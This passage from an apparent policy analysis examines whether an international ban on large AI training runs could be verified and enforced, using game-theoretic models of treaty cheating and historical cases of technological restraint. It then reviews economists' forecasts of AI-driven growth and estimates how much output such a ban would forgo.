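*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the source of several of these ratings, finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. The employees who signed the July letter also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI development deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, however, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

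Governments could start with cruder methods. Inspectors can live at a data centre, switch off any chips whose use they can't verify, and check that those chips stay off. Better tools would mainly let more people keep using permitted AI during a ban.

Inspectors might also learn a country's military or commercial secrets. An article in Lawfare suggests cryptographic techniques that let a country run an agreed check on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. Rivals have agreed to intrusive checks before. A database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) lists 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

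These checks on known chips can't reveal work on chips that inspectors haven't found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same point about secret research, which a government could carry out and use entirely in hidden data centres.

### What happens when somebody cheats

Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition block exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement from the start. If one of those countries began a prohibited project anyway, the coalition would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The United States and China together could put enormous pressure on most countries, but would find it much harder to force each other to comply. If China discovered a secret American training run, its most credible response would be to resume its own runs, which would end the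 ban.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines when that threat is enough to stop either country from cheating. The model covers a 36-month pause. It gives each government a score for every outcome:

| Outcome for one country | Score |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

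Monitoring exposes a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. If the other country finds out before the cheat has caught up, which takes w months, it restarts and both score 1.0. The chance that nobody finds out in time is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, which means m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring at a rate of m per month costs each country 27m. A country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 per month. The two conditions are compatible only if w is at least 6.9 months.

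At the start of the pause, a secret programme would take 12 months to catch up (w), which is long enough for an agreement to be possible. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and that total compute doubles every six months, so a programme that starts later has more compute and closes the same capability gap sooner. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on deterring cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either country.

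| Change to Gan's example | Shortest catch-up time at which an agreement works | Last month in which it works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research and verify it | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never works |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
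| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months | Never works |

Equal safety research makes the pause safer, raising its score from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. Cheaper monitoring has a larger effect, even without the extra safety research. That row ends at month 31.8 only because too little of the 36 months remains for a country that cheats to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, an agreement needs a catch-up time longer than the 12 months available even at the start.

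The last row is the most worrying for a real treaty because a rival six months behind but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months. China's investment in chips could therefore matter more to an agreement than the quality of its current models.

The dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says there is no evidence on how much governments value survival and control. The scores also assume much milder risks than Gan's own scenario of AI development. With that scenario's risks, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a rival cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible.

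Another assumption is that overtaking the paused leader gives the follower a decisive advantage. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

In the model, the minimum monitoring needed to deter a government that weighs up the scores detects a secret programme in time in only 32 percent of cases, so a government that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 percent at the start would take six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either country would accept. Supporters of a ban who think a single secret superintelligence could kill everyone would want that stronger protection.

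The assumption most open to change is that compute keeps growing. A ban on large runs would remove one of the main reasons for buying chips, and governments could also cap production. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time in the model would stop falling, and an agreement could last much longer. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI. They acknowledge that this would let a country break out quickly. If the coalition scrapped the chips and the chip factories, they say, breaking out might take a decade or more. Plan A's five-year pause would run past every date in the table, so it would need slower chip growth or far cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

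### Would governments give up something this valuable?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, doubt that rival governments would keep to a ban for long. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. They accept that governments could restrict training runs above roughly 10^27 FLOP for some time, because such runs need so much hardware. But they argue that training gets cheaper, and that AI that could replace most workers might raise output by orders of magnitude and give its owner an overwhelming military advantage.

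Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. A country that builds fewer nuclear power stations can generate electricity in other ways, but a country without nuclear weapons may be defenceless against one that has them. Arms control has limited the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it.

Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines, blueprints and expertise. By the 1840s the restrictions looked futile, and Parliament repealed them. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England did not meaningfully slow the spread of its technology.

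England's failure to keep its spinning machines from foreign rivals is a good warning about trying to contain a technology that already works. Foreign manufacturers could see English mills making money, and one skilled worker could carry much of the knowledge in memory. Model weights and training methods are just as easy to carry. But England was trying to protect its lead, so it used the machines as fast as it could and never asked its rivals to join it in giving them up. The episode therefore resembles American export controls more than a ban that the United States and China both obeyed. Smugglers would also find it much harder to reproduce an advanced chip factory than a spinning machine.

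Governments and professions have restrained several other valuable technologies for decades, by various means.

| Technology | What held it back | What people gave up | How well the restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Safety rules that raised costs | Low-carbon electricity | Utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years; other countries kept building |
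| Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet | Opposition from scientists and campaigners | A possible way to limit global warming | Research has stayed small, without a general ban |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Ethical rules and regulators | Faster testing of some vaccines | Such trials remain rare |
| Genetically edited babies | Laws and professional norms | Possible prevention of inherited diseases | A researcher in China broke the norm and went to prison |
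| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty and a strong taboo | A weapon of doubtful military use | The Soviet Union signed, then ran a large secret programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties, alliances and export controls | Military power and security | Nine states have them, far fewer than could build them |

People who think AI could join this list point out that a regulator can stifle one industry while the rest of the economy carries on. American growth continued after utilities stopped ordering reactors, though cheaper nuclear power might have made it faster. Innovation also tends to happen in a few places with the right investors, universities and skilled workers, and it often doesn't move when regulation stops it there. Copying a finished technology is much easier, which helps explain England's failure. On this argument, governments have a better chance of preventing new AI capabilities than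 of containing existing ones.

Countries lost fairly little by giving up the civilian technologies. None expected geoengineering or edited babies to multiply its output, and a country that held back while others went ahead did not risk losing a war. The weapons are closer to what Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind, and attempts to restrict them have a worse record. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, so the Soviet programme mainly shows what can happen to an agreement without verification. Having only nine nuclear-armed states is a considerable success if the aim is to reduce the risk of war, but people who fear superintelligence would consider a ban that nine states broke a complete failure.

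However, the incentives Erdil and Besiroglu describe become overwhelming only once political leaders are convinced that AI could transform their economies or armies. Many leaders may still doubt this, since inventors have often promised more than they delivered, and their doubts make restraint easier. Those doubts would end if a country's output visibly surged because of AI.

History suggests that a ban could last for a few decades if leaders were unsure of AI's value or afraid of it. There is no clear case of rivals jointly giving up something they all expected to make them several times richer, though Erdil and Besiroglu note that hardly any technologies of that kind have existed. They accept that regulation could delay AI's effects, but doubt that it could do so for several decades. Even if they are right, a ban meant to give safety researchers ten more years could succeed.

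### Would a lasting ban need oppressive surveillance?

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that cheaper training would force governments to monitor more and more people. If training eventually needed no more energy or data than a human brain, governments would have to look for it almost everywhere. Scher and colleagues agree that consumer computers would become dangerous if methods kept improving threefold a year. They think governments might be unable to monitor so many machines and would be wrong to try.

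A new ban would directly affect far fewer people. Governments would inspect chip factories and data centres, and interview the thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of researchers who could advance the most capable AI. Most companies and households would notice only that AI products had stopped improving.

Some proposed measures would be much more intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes software that would scan everything people send to AI models, and everything the models produce, for signs of forbidden research. People often use these models for private matters, and a government could easily adapt the software to look for political dissent.

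Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates tools a government could abuse, but they think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and has not become a dictatorship. They would limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control among several countries.

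This reply compares a ban that works with a superintelligence that arrives soon and does what its owners want. If the ban failed, people could end up with both the surveillance and the concentration of power. The proposed safeguards would also protect people less in some countries than in others. Whistleblowers in an authoritarian state would risk prison and couldn't rely on courts or newspapers, so foreign inspectors there would depend more on physical checks.

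Nuclear power and gene editing suggest that governments can restrain a technology for decades by controlling a few facilities and professions. For AI, this would work only while dangerous training required large computing clusters. Restrictions on research would prolong that period. A government that rejected them as too oppressive might later have to choose between monitoring ordinary computers and letting the ban end.

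## How much growth could more capable AI bring?

A lasting ban would forgo the growth that the prevented AI would have brought, and economists disagree widely about how much that is. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Forecasters disagree about which work AI will be able to do, how quickly businesses will adopt it and whether it can take over research.

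Growth rates make these differences look smaller than they are. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest asking instead how much richer people will be in fifteen years. At 2 percent a year, roughly the recent American rate, output grows by about a third in that time. At 4.7 percent it doubles, and at 16.6 percent it grows tenfold. At 30 percent, the threshold for explosive growth, it grows about fiftyfold.

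### An economy that can build its workers

The case for explosive growth is that AI could remove a limit on today's growth, the supply of workers. An economy can use its output to build more machines but not more people, and each new machine adds less when there are no extra people to run it. If AI could do people's work, investment would enlarge the workforce too. Some of the AI workers would do research, which would make all the other workers more productive.

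Erdil and Besiroglu express this with a standard growth equation:

output = A × K^β

A is the level of technology. K is capital, which now includes the computers that run AI workers, and β measures how strongly output responds to it. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output.

Technology also improves as the economy does more research, although new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from American data which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises A by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If β is 1, doubling both capital and research would therefore multiply output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The economy could reinvest the surplus, so the next doubling would come sooner, and growth would keep speeding up. This happens whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1. Growth would fail to speed up only if β were below 0.68, meaning that doubling the number of machines and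 AI workers raised output by less than about 60 percent.

Something similar may already have happened, slowly. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, and growth accelerated. That stopped when people in richer countries began having fewer children.

Explosive growth is possible in these models even if technology stands still, provided AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an economy investing a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than about $15,000 to build. They estimate that the actual cost is also $15,000 if matching a brain takes 10^15 operations a second. If it takes 10^16, the cost is $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely until chips get much cheaper. They expected chip prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would close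 a tenfold gap in a little over eight years. The estimate leaves out robots, and an industrial robot can cost $100,000.

Adding workers doesn't automatically raise income per person, which would stay the same if a country's population and output both doubled. AI workers don't consume the output, so people would have more of it, but it may be harder to improve what each person has than to produce the same things for more people. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth harder if AI didn't also speed up research. But they argue that existing technology leaves plenty of room for improvement, since giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would take orders of magnitude more output.

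Erdil and Besiroglu see an about even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory doesn't rule out explosive growth, and they build a textbook model that produces it. But they doubt that the assumptions behind such models will hold in the next ten to fifteen years.

### If AI can do only part of the work

One of those assumptions is that AI can do nearly everything. Erdil and Besiroglu also work out what happens if it can't. In this model, output depends on many tasks, and a parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is negative when the tasks need each other, as an operation needs both a surgeon and an anaesthetist. The more negative it is, the more a shortage in one task holds back the rest. If AI can cheaply do everything except a share f of the tasks, output rises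 by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

For f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, the exponent is −2, and 0.1^(−2) is 100.

That hundredfold gain is the product of two tenfold gains. One comes from having an unlimited supply of everything AI can do. The other comes from people moving from the automated tasks to the remaining tenth, which then has ten times as many workers. This second gain disappears if extra workers are no use in the remaining tasks, perhaps because those tasks depend on land or on waiting for an experiment to finish. The factor is then only f^(1 ÷ ρ), as the last column shows.

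| Share of tasks AI can't do (f) | ρ | Output multiplied by | Same, if extra workers don't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | −2 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | −4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider values of ρ between −1.2 and −0.14 plausible, and think ρ would have to be below about −2 to prevent massive gains. Their range comes from studies of how easily American businesses replace labour with capital, which may be a poor guide to how easily one task can substitute for another. But the result depends even more on f. Raising f from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the gain from 100-fold to fourfold, while lowering ρ from −1 to −2 cuts it only to 32-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have no good information on f.

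The formula also assumes unlimited AI input to automated tasks. In the main example, the gain would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold if each of those tasks received only ten times its original input, and about 53-fold if each received a hundred times. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware at the time they wrote could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Large gains would need far more chips than existed then, as well as better software.

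The formula gives the size of the gain but not how long it takes. A hundredfold rise over ten years is growth of 58 percent a year. Spread over thirty years, the same rise is 17 percent a year, which is well short of explosive growth.

### Why some economists expect about 1 percent

If AI took over only 5 percent of tasks, the same formula would give a gain of just 11 percent at ρ = −1, even with unlimited AI input. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, expects businesses to automate about that share of tasks. His estimate of the gain is far lower than 11 percent because he assumes AI will do those tasks only somewhat more cheaply than people do.

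The method multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = share of output from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost

The gain is in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu's original inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 percent over ten years. Output would rise by more because businesses would also invest. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives Acemoglu's range for the rise in output as 0.93 to 1.16 percent with modest investment, and 1.40 to 1.56 percent with a large investment boom.

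Acemoglu has not raised these figures as AI has improved. In June 2026 his estimates were 0.55 percent for productivity and 1 to 1.5 percent for output (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

Other economists have used much the same formula and reached far higher results. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose a higher value than Acemoglu for every input, and these differences multiply to make their estimated gain about ten times his. The last three columns show scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute.

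| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7% in six years | 3.1% in six years | 13.4% in six years |

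(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages, so multiplying their columns gives slightly less than the published gains.)

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that by 2030 the American economy would be 1.6 percent larger than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent larger in the substantial one and 32 percent larger in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, but unemployment rises to nearly 12 percent. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not say which scenario is most likely.

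The formula is easy to misuse when the savings are large. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how quickly people finished consulting, data analysis and management tasks using different models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by a further 8 percent. The paper projected this trend forward and used Acemoglu's framework to estimate a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years. But it used a 175 percent rise in productivity where the framework requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent. A worker who is 175 percent more productive costs 64 percent less per task. With that figure, the formula gives about 7 percent, close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

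Acemoglu's forecast conflicts less with Erdil and Besiroglu's than it appears to, because the two cover different kinds of AI. Acemoglu's covers AI that does a limited set of tasks somewhat more cheaply, and he told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", meaning AI with general abilities like a person's. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that such AI exists. Acemoglu's forecast of 1 percent is therefore of little use for estimating the growth that would come from the AI a ban is meant to prevent.

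### What could hold growth back

Acemoglu separates easy tasks, where success is simple to measure and follows directly from what the worker does, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. AI learns the easy tasks quickly, but it has no clear measure of success to learn from on the hard ones, so Acemoglu expects it to do little better there than imitate an average person. Health care alone accounts for about 18 percent of American output, and much of that work is hard in this sense. Anton Korinek, who led the Anthropic scenarios, sees difficulty as a continuum and expects AI to keep progressing to harder tasks.

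AI's recent proofs in mathematics show that it can do some extremely difficult work. But a computer can check a proof, whereas good work in nursing or management is much harder to recognise, so the proofs are weaker evidence of what AI can do in those fields.

Progress in the easy tasks may also add less to growth over time. When software or accounting becomes cheap, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things like health care and education, where productivity rises slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Moll and Imas similarly argue that double-digit growth requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, instead of shifting to goods that need scarce materials or to services they want from another person.

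Their other conditions are that automation spreads quickly through the economy, that customers can afford the extra output and firms invest to produce it, that AI-enabled cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain, and that AI automates research. They think it unlikely that all five will soon hold at once. They suggest 4 to 5 percent growth as a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, though they don't call it a forecast. They have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

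AI Frontiers estimates that adoption took about forty years for electricity and twenty for computers. Businesses had to reorganise before they gained much from either. AI could shorten this process by helping with its own installation, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records. But it can't decide who is liable when it misses a tumour, and hospitals may delay using it until that is settled.

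Physical limits would slow growth even if AI were brilliant and everyone wanted to use it. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Even if an AI designs a drug in an hour, a trial still has to run until patients get better or worse, and extra researchers can't speed that up. AI Frontiers found in May 2026 that drug approvals were taking as long as before and that American patents per researcher had not obviously risen. This evidence is early, since a drug that AI helped to design last year would not be on sale yet.

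Erdil and Besiroglu take such bottlenecks seriously but complain that critics rarely calculate how fast an economy could grow before the bottlenecks limit it. An energy shortage might rule out growth of 30 percent a year and still allow 10 percent, far faster than any rich country has sustained. The objections are therefore stronger against explosive growth in the next decade than against large gains over several decades.

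### What AI has added to output so far

Most of AI's measurable effect on output comes from building data centres. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the building boom had raised American output by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. Spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of output, but roughly three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards American output.

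The stock market boom made shareholders richer and encouraged them to spend. Including that spending doubles the effect to about 0.6 percent. Furman warns that this estimate comes from one model and that much of the gain could vanish if share prices fell.

These figures measure demand, the money people spend because of AI. They leave out any increase in what workers can produce, which is the subject of the growth models. Furman sees signs of such an increase but calls them "debatable and not large". In July, Furman told 冯 (2026) that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, in an article for the Chinese news service Yicai, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*.

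American workers have become more productive, but it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. Output per hour rose by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity, which removes the effect of working existing people and equipment harder, rose by 0.07 percent, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on overall productivity to be small so far and attribute the recent improvement mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

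Other economists are more optimistic about the same period. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that the 2025 figures showed businesses starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI, though it would take several more good periods to confirm this. Imas changed position in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official data, and now sees signs of AI's effect in the data.

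Businesses report little change from AI so far. The economist Nick Bloom presented a survey of executives at Princeton in February 2026. Of those who answered, 91 percent said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, they thought it had raised sales by 0.24 percent in total and expected it to raise them by 2.25 percent over the next three years.

Small effects so far don't rule out large ones later. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and much of this evidence predates the strongest models of 2026. But anyone who expects growth of 15 percent by 2030 has to explain how an effect that economists can barely detect now will become that large within four years.

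### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) published the best survey on the question in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, both around 2030 and in the late 2040s. Official and private medium-term forecasts are around 2 percent.

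Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI progress were rapid. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Even if it happened, their median forecast for the late 2040s was growth of only 3.5 percent a year. Superforecasters predicted 4 percent and the AI specialists 5.3 percent.

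This is hard to reconcile with Erdil and Besiroglu's models, which would predict much faster growth from such AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the economists' written reasons, which include slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy. The economists were also very unsure, and considered it 80 percent likely that growth would be between 1 and 7 percent a year.

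The survey suggests that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive, so new demonstrations of what AI can do may not settle the argument about growth. Respondents answered before this year's advances in mathematics and AI research, so their answers are somewhat dated. Only a small fraction of the experts Karger and colleagues invited took part.

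The table compares the main forecasts. Three of them come from the Wharton Budget Model, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the bank Goldman Sachs, which Karger and colleagues or *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cite. Some forecasts give only what AI adds, while others give total growth.

| Forecast | Horizon | Definition | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | Added to US output | 1 to 1.5% in total, or 0.10 to 0.15 points a year |
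| Wharton Budget Model | To 2035 | Added to US output | 1.5% in total, or about 0.15 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Ten years | Added to total factor productivity | About 0.7 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs | Ten years | Added to world output | 7% in total, or about 0.7 points a year |
| OECD | Ten years | Added to output per worker or hour in countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
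| Korinek and colleagues, modest | To 2030 | Added to US output | 1.6% in total |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | To 2030 | Added to US output | 8.3% in total |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | To 2030 | Added to US output | 32% in total, with total growth reaching 15% a year |
| Furman | Not fixed | Total growth in US output per hour | About 2.5% a year, up from 1.5% |
| Surveyed economists | Late 2040s | Total US growth | 2.5% a year |
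| Surveyed economists, if AI progress is rapid | Late 2040s | Total US growth | 3.5% a year |
| Surveyed AI specialists, if AI progress is rapid | Late 2040s | Total US growth | 5.3% a year |
| Moll and Imas | 10 to 15 years | Total growth in advanced economies | 4 to 5% a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | By 2100 | Total world growth | Above 30% a year, with about even odds |

Even the cautious forecasts imply large economic gains if the faster growth lasts long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that growth of 3.5 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent would make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050, a difference of $11 trillion in annual output.

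Median forecasts also leave out small chances of very fast growth, which could matter more when estimating how much growth a ban would forgo. If AI had a 5 percent chance of making output ten times what it would otherwise be, that chance alone would raise expected output by 45 percent. The expected loss from a ban can therefore be large even if explosive growth is unlikely.

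## How much of that growth would a ban give up?

A ban on large training runs would forgo only part of the growth that AI might bring. People could keep using the models they already have, and output would rise as more businesses learned to use them well. Growth that depends on better models would be delayed until the ban ended, and much of it might never come if the ban were permanent.

### What a delay costs

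Suppose new AI would raise growth from g0 to g1 as soon as developers could train it, and a ban puts this off by D years. During the ban, the economy grows at g0 when it could have grown at g1. Afterwards it grows at g1, as it would have without the ban, so it never makes up the lost ground. At every later date, output equals what it would have been without the ban multiplied by

e^(−(g1 − g0) × D)

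If growth would have risen from 2 to 5 percent, a two-year ban gives an exponent of −0.03 × 2 = −0.06, and output is 6 percent lower. If growth would have risen to 30 percent, the exponent is −0.56 and output is 43 percent lower. (The formula assumes that growth compounds continuously. With rates that compound once a year, the second loss is 38 percent.)

| Growth with new AI, up from 2% | Output lost after a 2-year ban | After 10 years | After 20 years |
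|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 3.5% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 6% | 26% | 45% |
| 10% | 15% | 55% | 80% |
| 30% | 43% | 94% | 99.6% |

The top row corresponds to the upper end of Acemoglu's forecast. If that forecast is right, even a twenty-year ban would give up less growth than a two-year ban would if new AI brought growth of 5 percent. The growth forecast therefore matters at least as much as the length of the ban.

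When growth is very fast, percentage losses can make a short ban look worse than it is. At 30 percent growth a year, an economy 43 percent smaller than it would have been without the ban is only about 22 months behind. Ten years after the start of a two-year ban, output would be 11.5 times its starting level, compared with 20 times without the ban. People would be much richer than today in both cases, but anyone who died before the delayed gains arrived would miss them.

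The formula leaves out two things that reduce the loss. Existing models can raise growth during the ban, and developers may catch up after it ends.

### Growth from the models people already have

If wider use of existing models would raise growth on its own, that higher rate replaces g0 in the formula. Suppose it would raise growth from 2 to 3 percent. If new models would have had a moderate effect, bringing growth to 5 percent, the loss from a two-year ban falls from 6 percent of output to 4. If they would have caused explosive growth of 30 percent, the loss falls only from 43 percent to 42.

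A ban on training would also free chips to run existing models. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan assumes that a leading company uses half its compute to improve its models and 45 percent to serve customers. If a ban moved the research half to customers, they would have about twice as much. Gan takes the monthly value of AI services to be proportional to

√(quality of the model × compute serving customers)

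so customers would immediately get about 45 percent more value from the same model. Without the ban they would get better models instead. On Gan's numbers, those improvements become worth more than the extra chips after about twelve and a half months. By month 18, customers under the ban would be getting less than half of what they could have had. This assumes that quality rises tenfold in 18 months. If models improved more slowly, the extra chips would make up for the ban for longer.

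Some of the largest gains might come from robots. Peter McCluskey, an individual investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks AI already has nearly enough general intelligence for robots to transform the economy. The remaining work is mostly ordinary engineering, which a ban would slow only a little, and robot companies would no longer have to compete with AI labs for the same resources. But training robots also takes a lot of compute, partly because developers generate much of the data in simulations. A limit of 10^24 FLOP could stop the larger training runs unless they were exempt.

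Limits on post-training would also affect how much growth a ban gives up. A hospital or bank may need a developer to adapt a general model to its work, and MIRI's draft would allow only light changes to the largest models. A ban that restricted new pre-training but allowed plenty of fine-tuning would preserve more of the growth from existing models, but it would also let people make those models more dangerous.

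### Is capability or adoption the limit?

How much more existing models can add to output depends on why AI has added so little so far. If businesses have not yet learned to use them, output could keep rising for years without any new training. If the models can't do enough of the work, growth has to come from better ones.

Software is a good place to look for evidence because programmers adopted AI early and each stage of their work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared the two over the following months.

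The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the programmer; and agents that complete a whole task unsupervised. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 percent. Adding the second generation took the increase to about 140 percent, and adding the third took it to 180 percent.

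Finished software increased far less. With all three kinds of tool, programmers worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. The gap was widest for lines of code. Agents that work alongside programmers increased the number of lines by 741 percent but the number of releases by only 20 percent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing the code and deciding when it is ready. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. This corresponds to ρ = −3 in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth formula, well outside the range Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible. If AI could cheaply do all but a tenth of tasks, output would rise about 22-fold at that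 value, compared with 100-fold at their central value of −1. A stylised estimate for one industry can't establish the value for a whole economy, but it suggests that Erdil and Besiroglu's range may be too optimistic.

Consumers have noticed even less. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase across four software marketplaces in how much people used new apps in their first three months, and a growing share of the apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover the good ones. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

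Better models still increased software releases. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 percent, so programmers would have missed about two thirds of the eventual increase if AI had stopped improving there. The effects also grew around major model launches. Among the agents that work alongside programmers, Anthropic's Claude Code raised releases by 29 percent, while the other two had no measurable effect. Newer agents can take over some of the later stages, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow if that continues.

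The software evidence therefore suggests that better models do produce growth, but much less than the improvement in what the models can do. It doesn't show how much of that improvement needed larger training runs. Agents depend heavily on post-training and on the software around the model, so a ban that limited only pre-training might have allowed some of that improvement.

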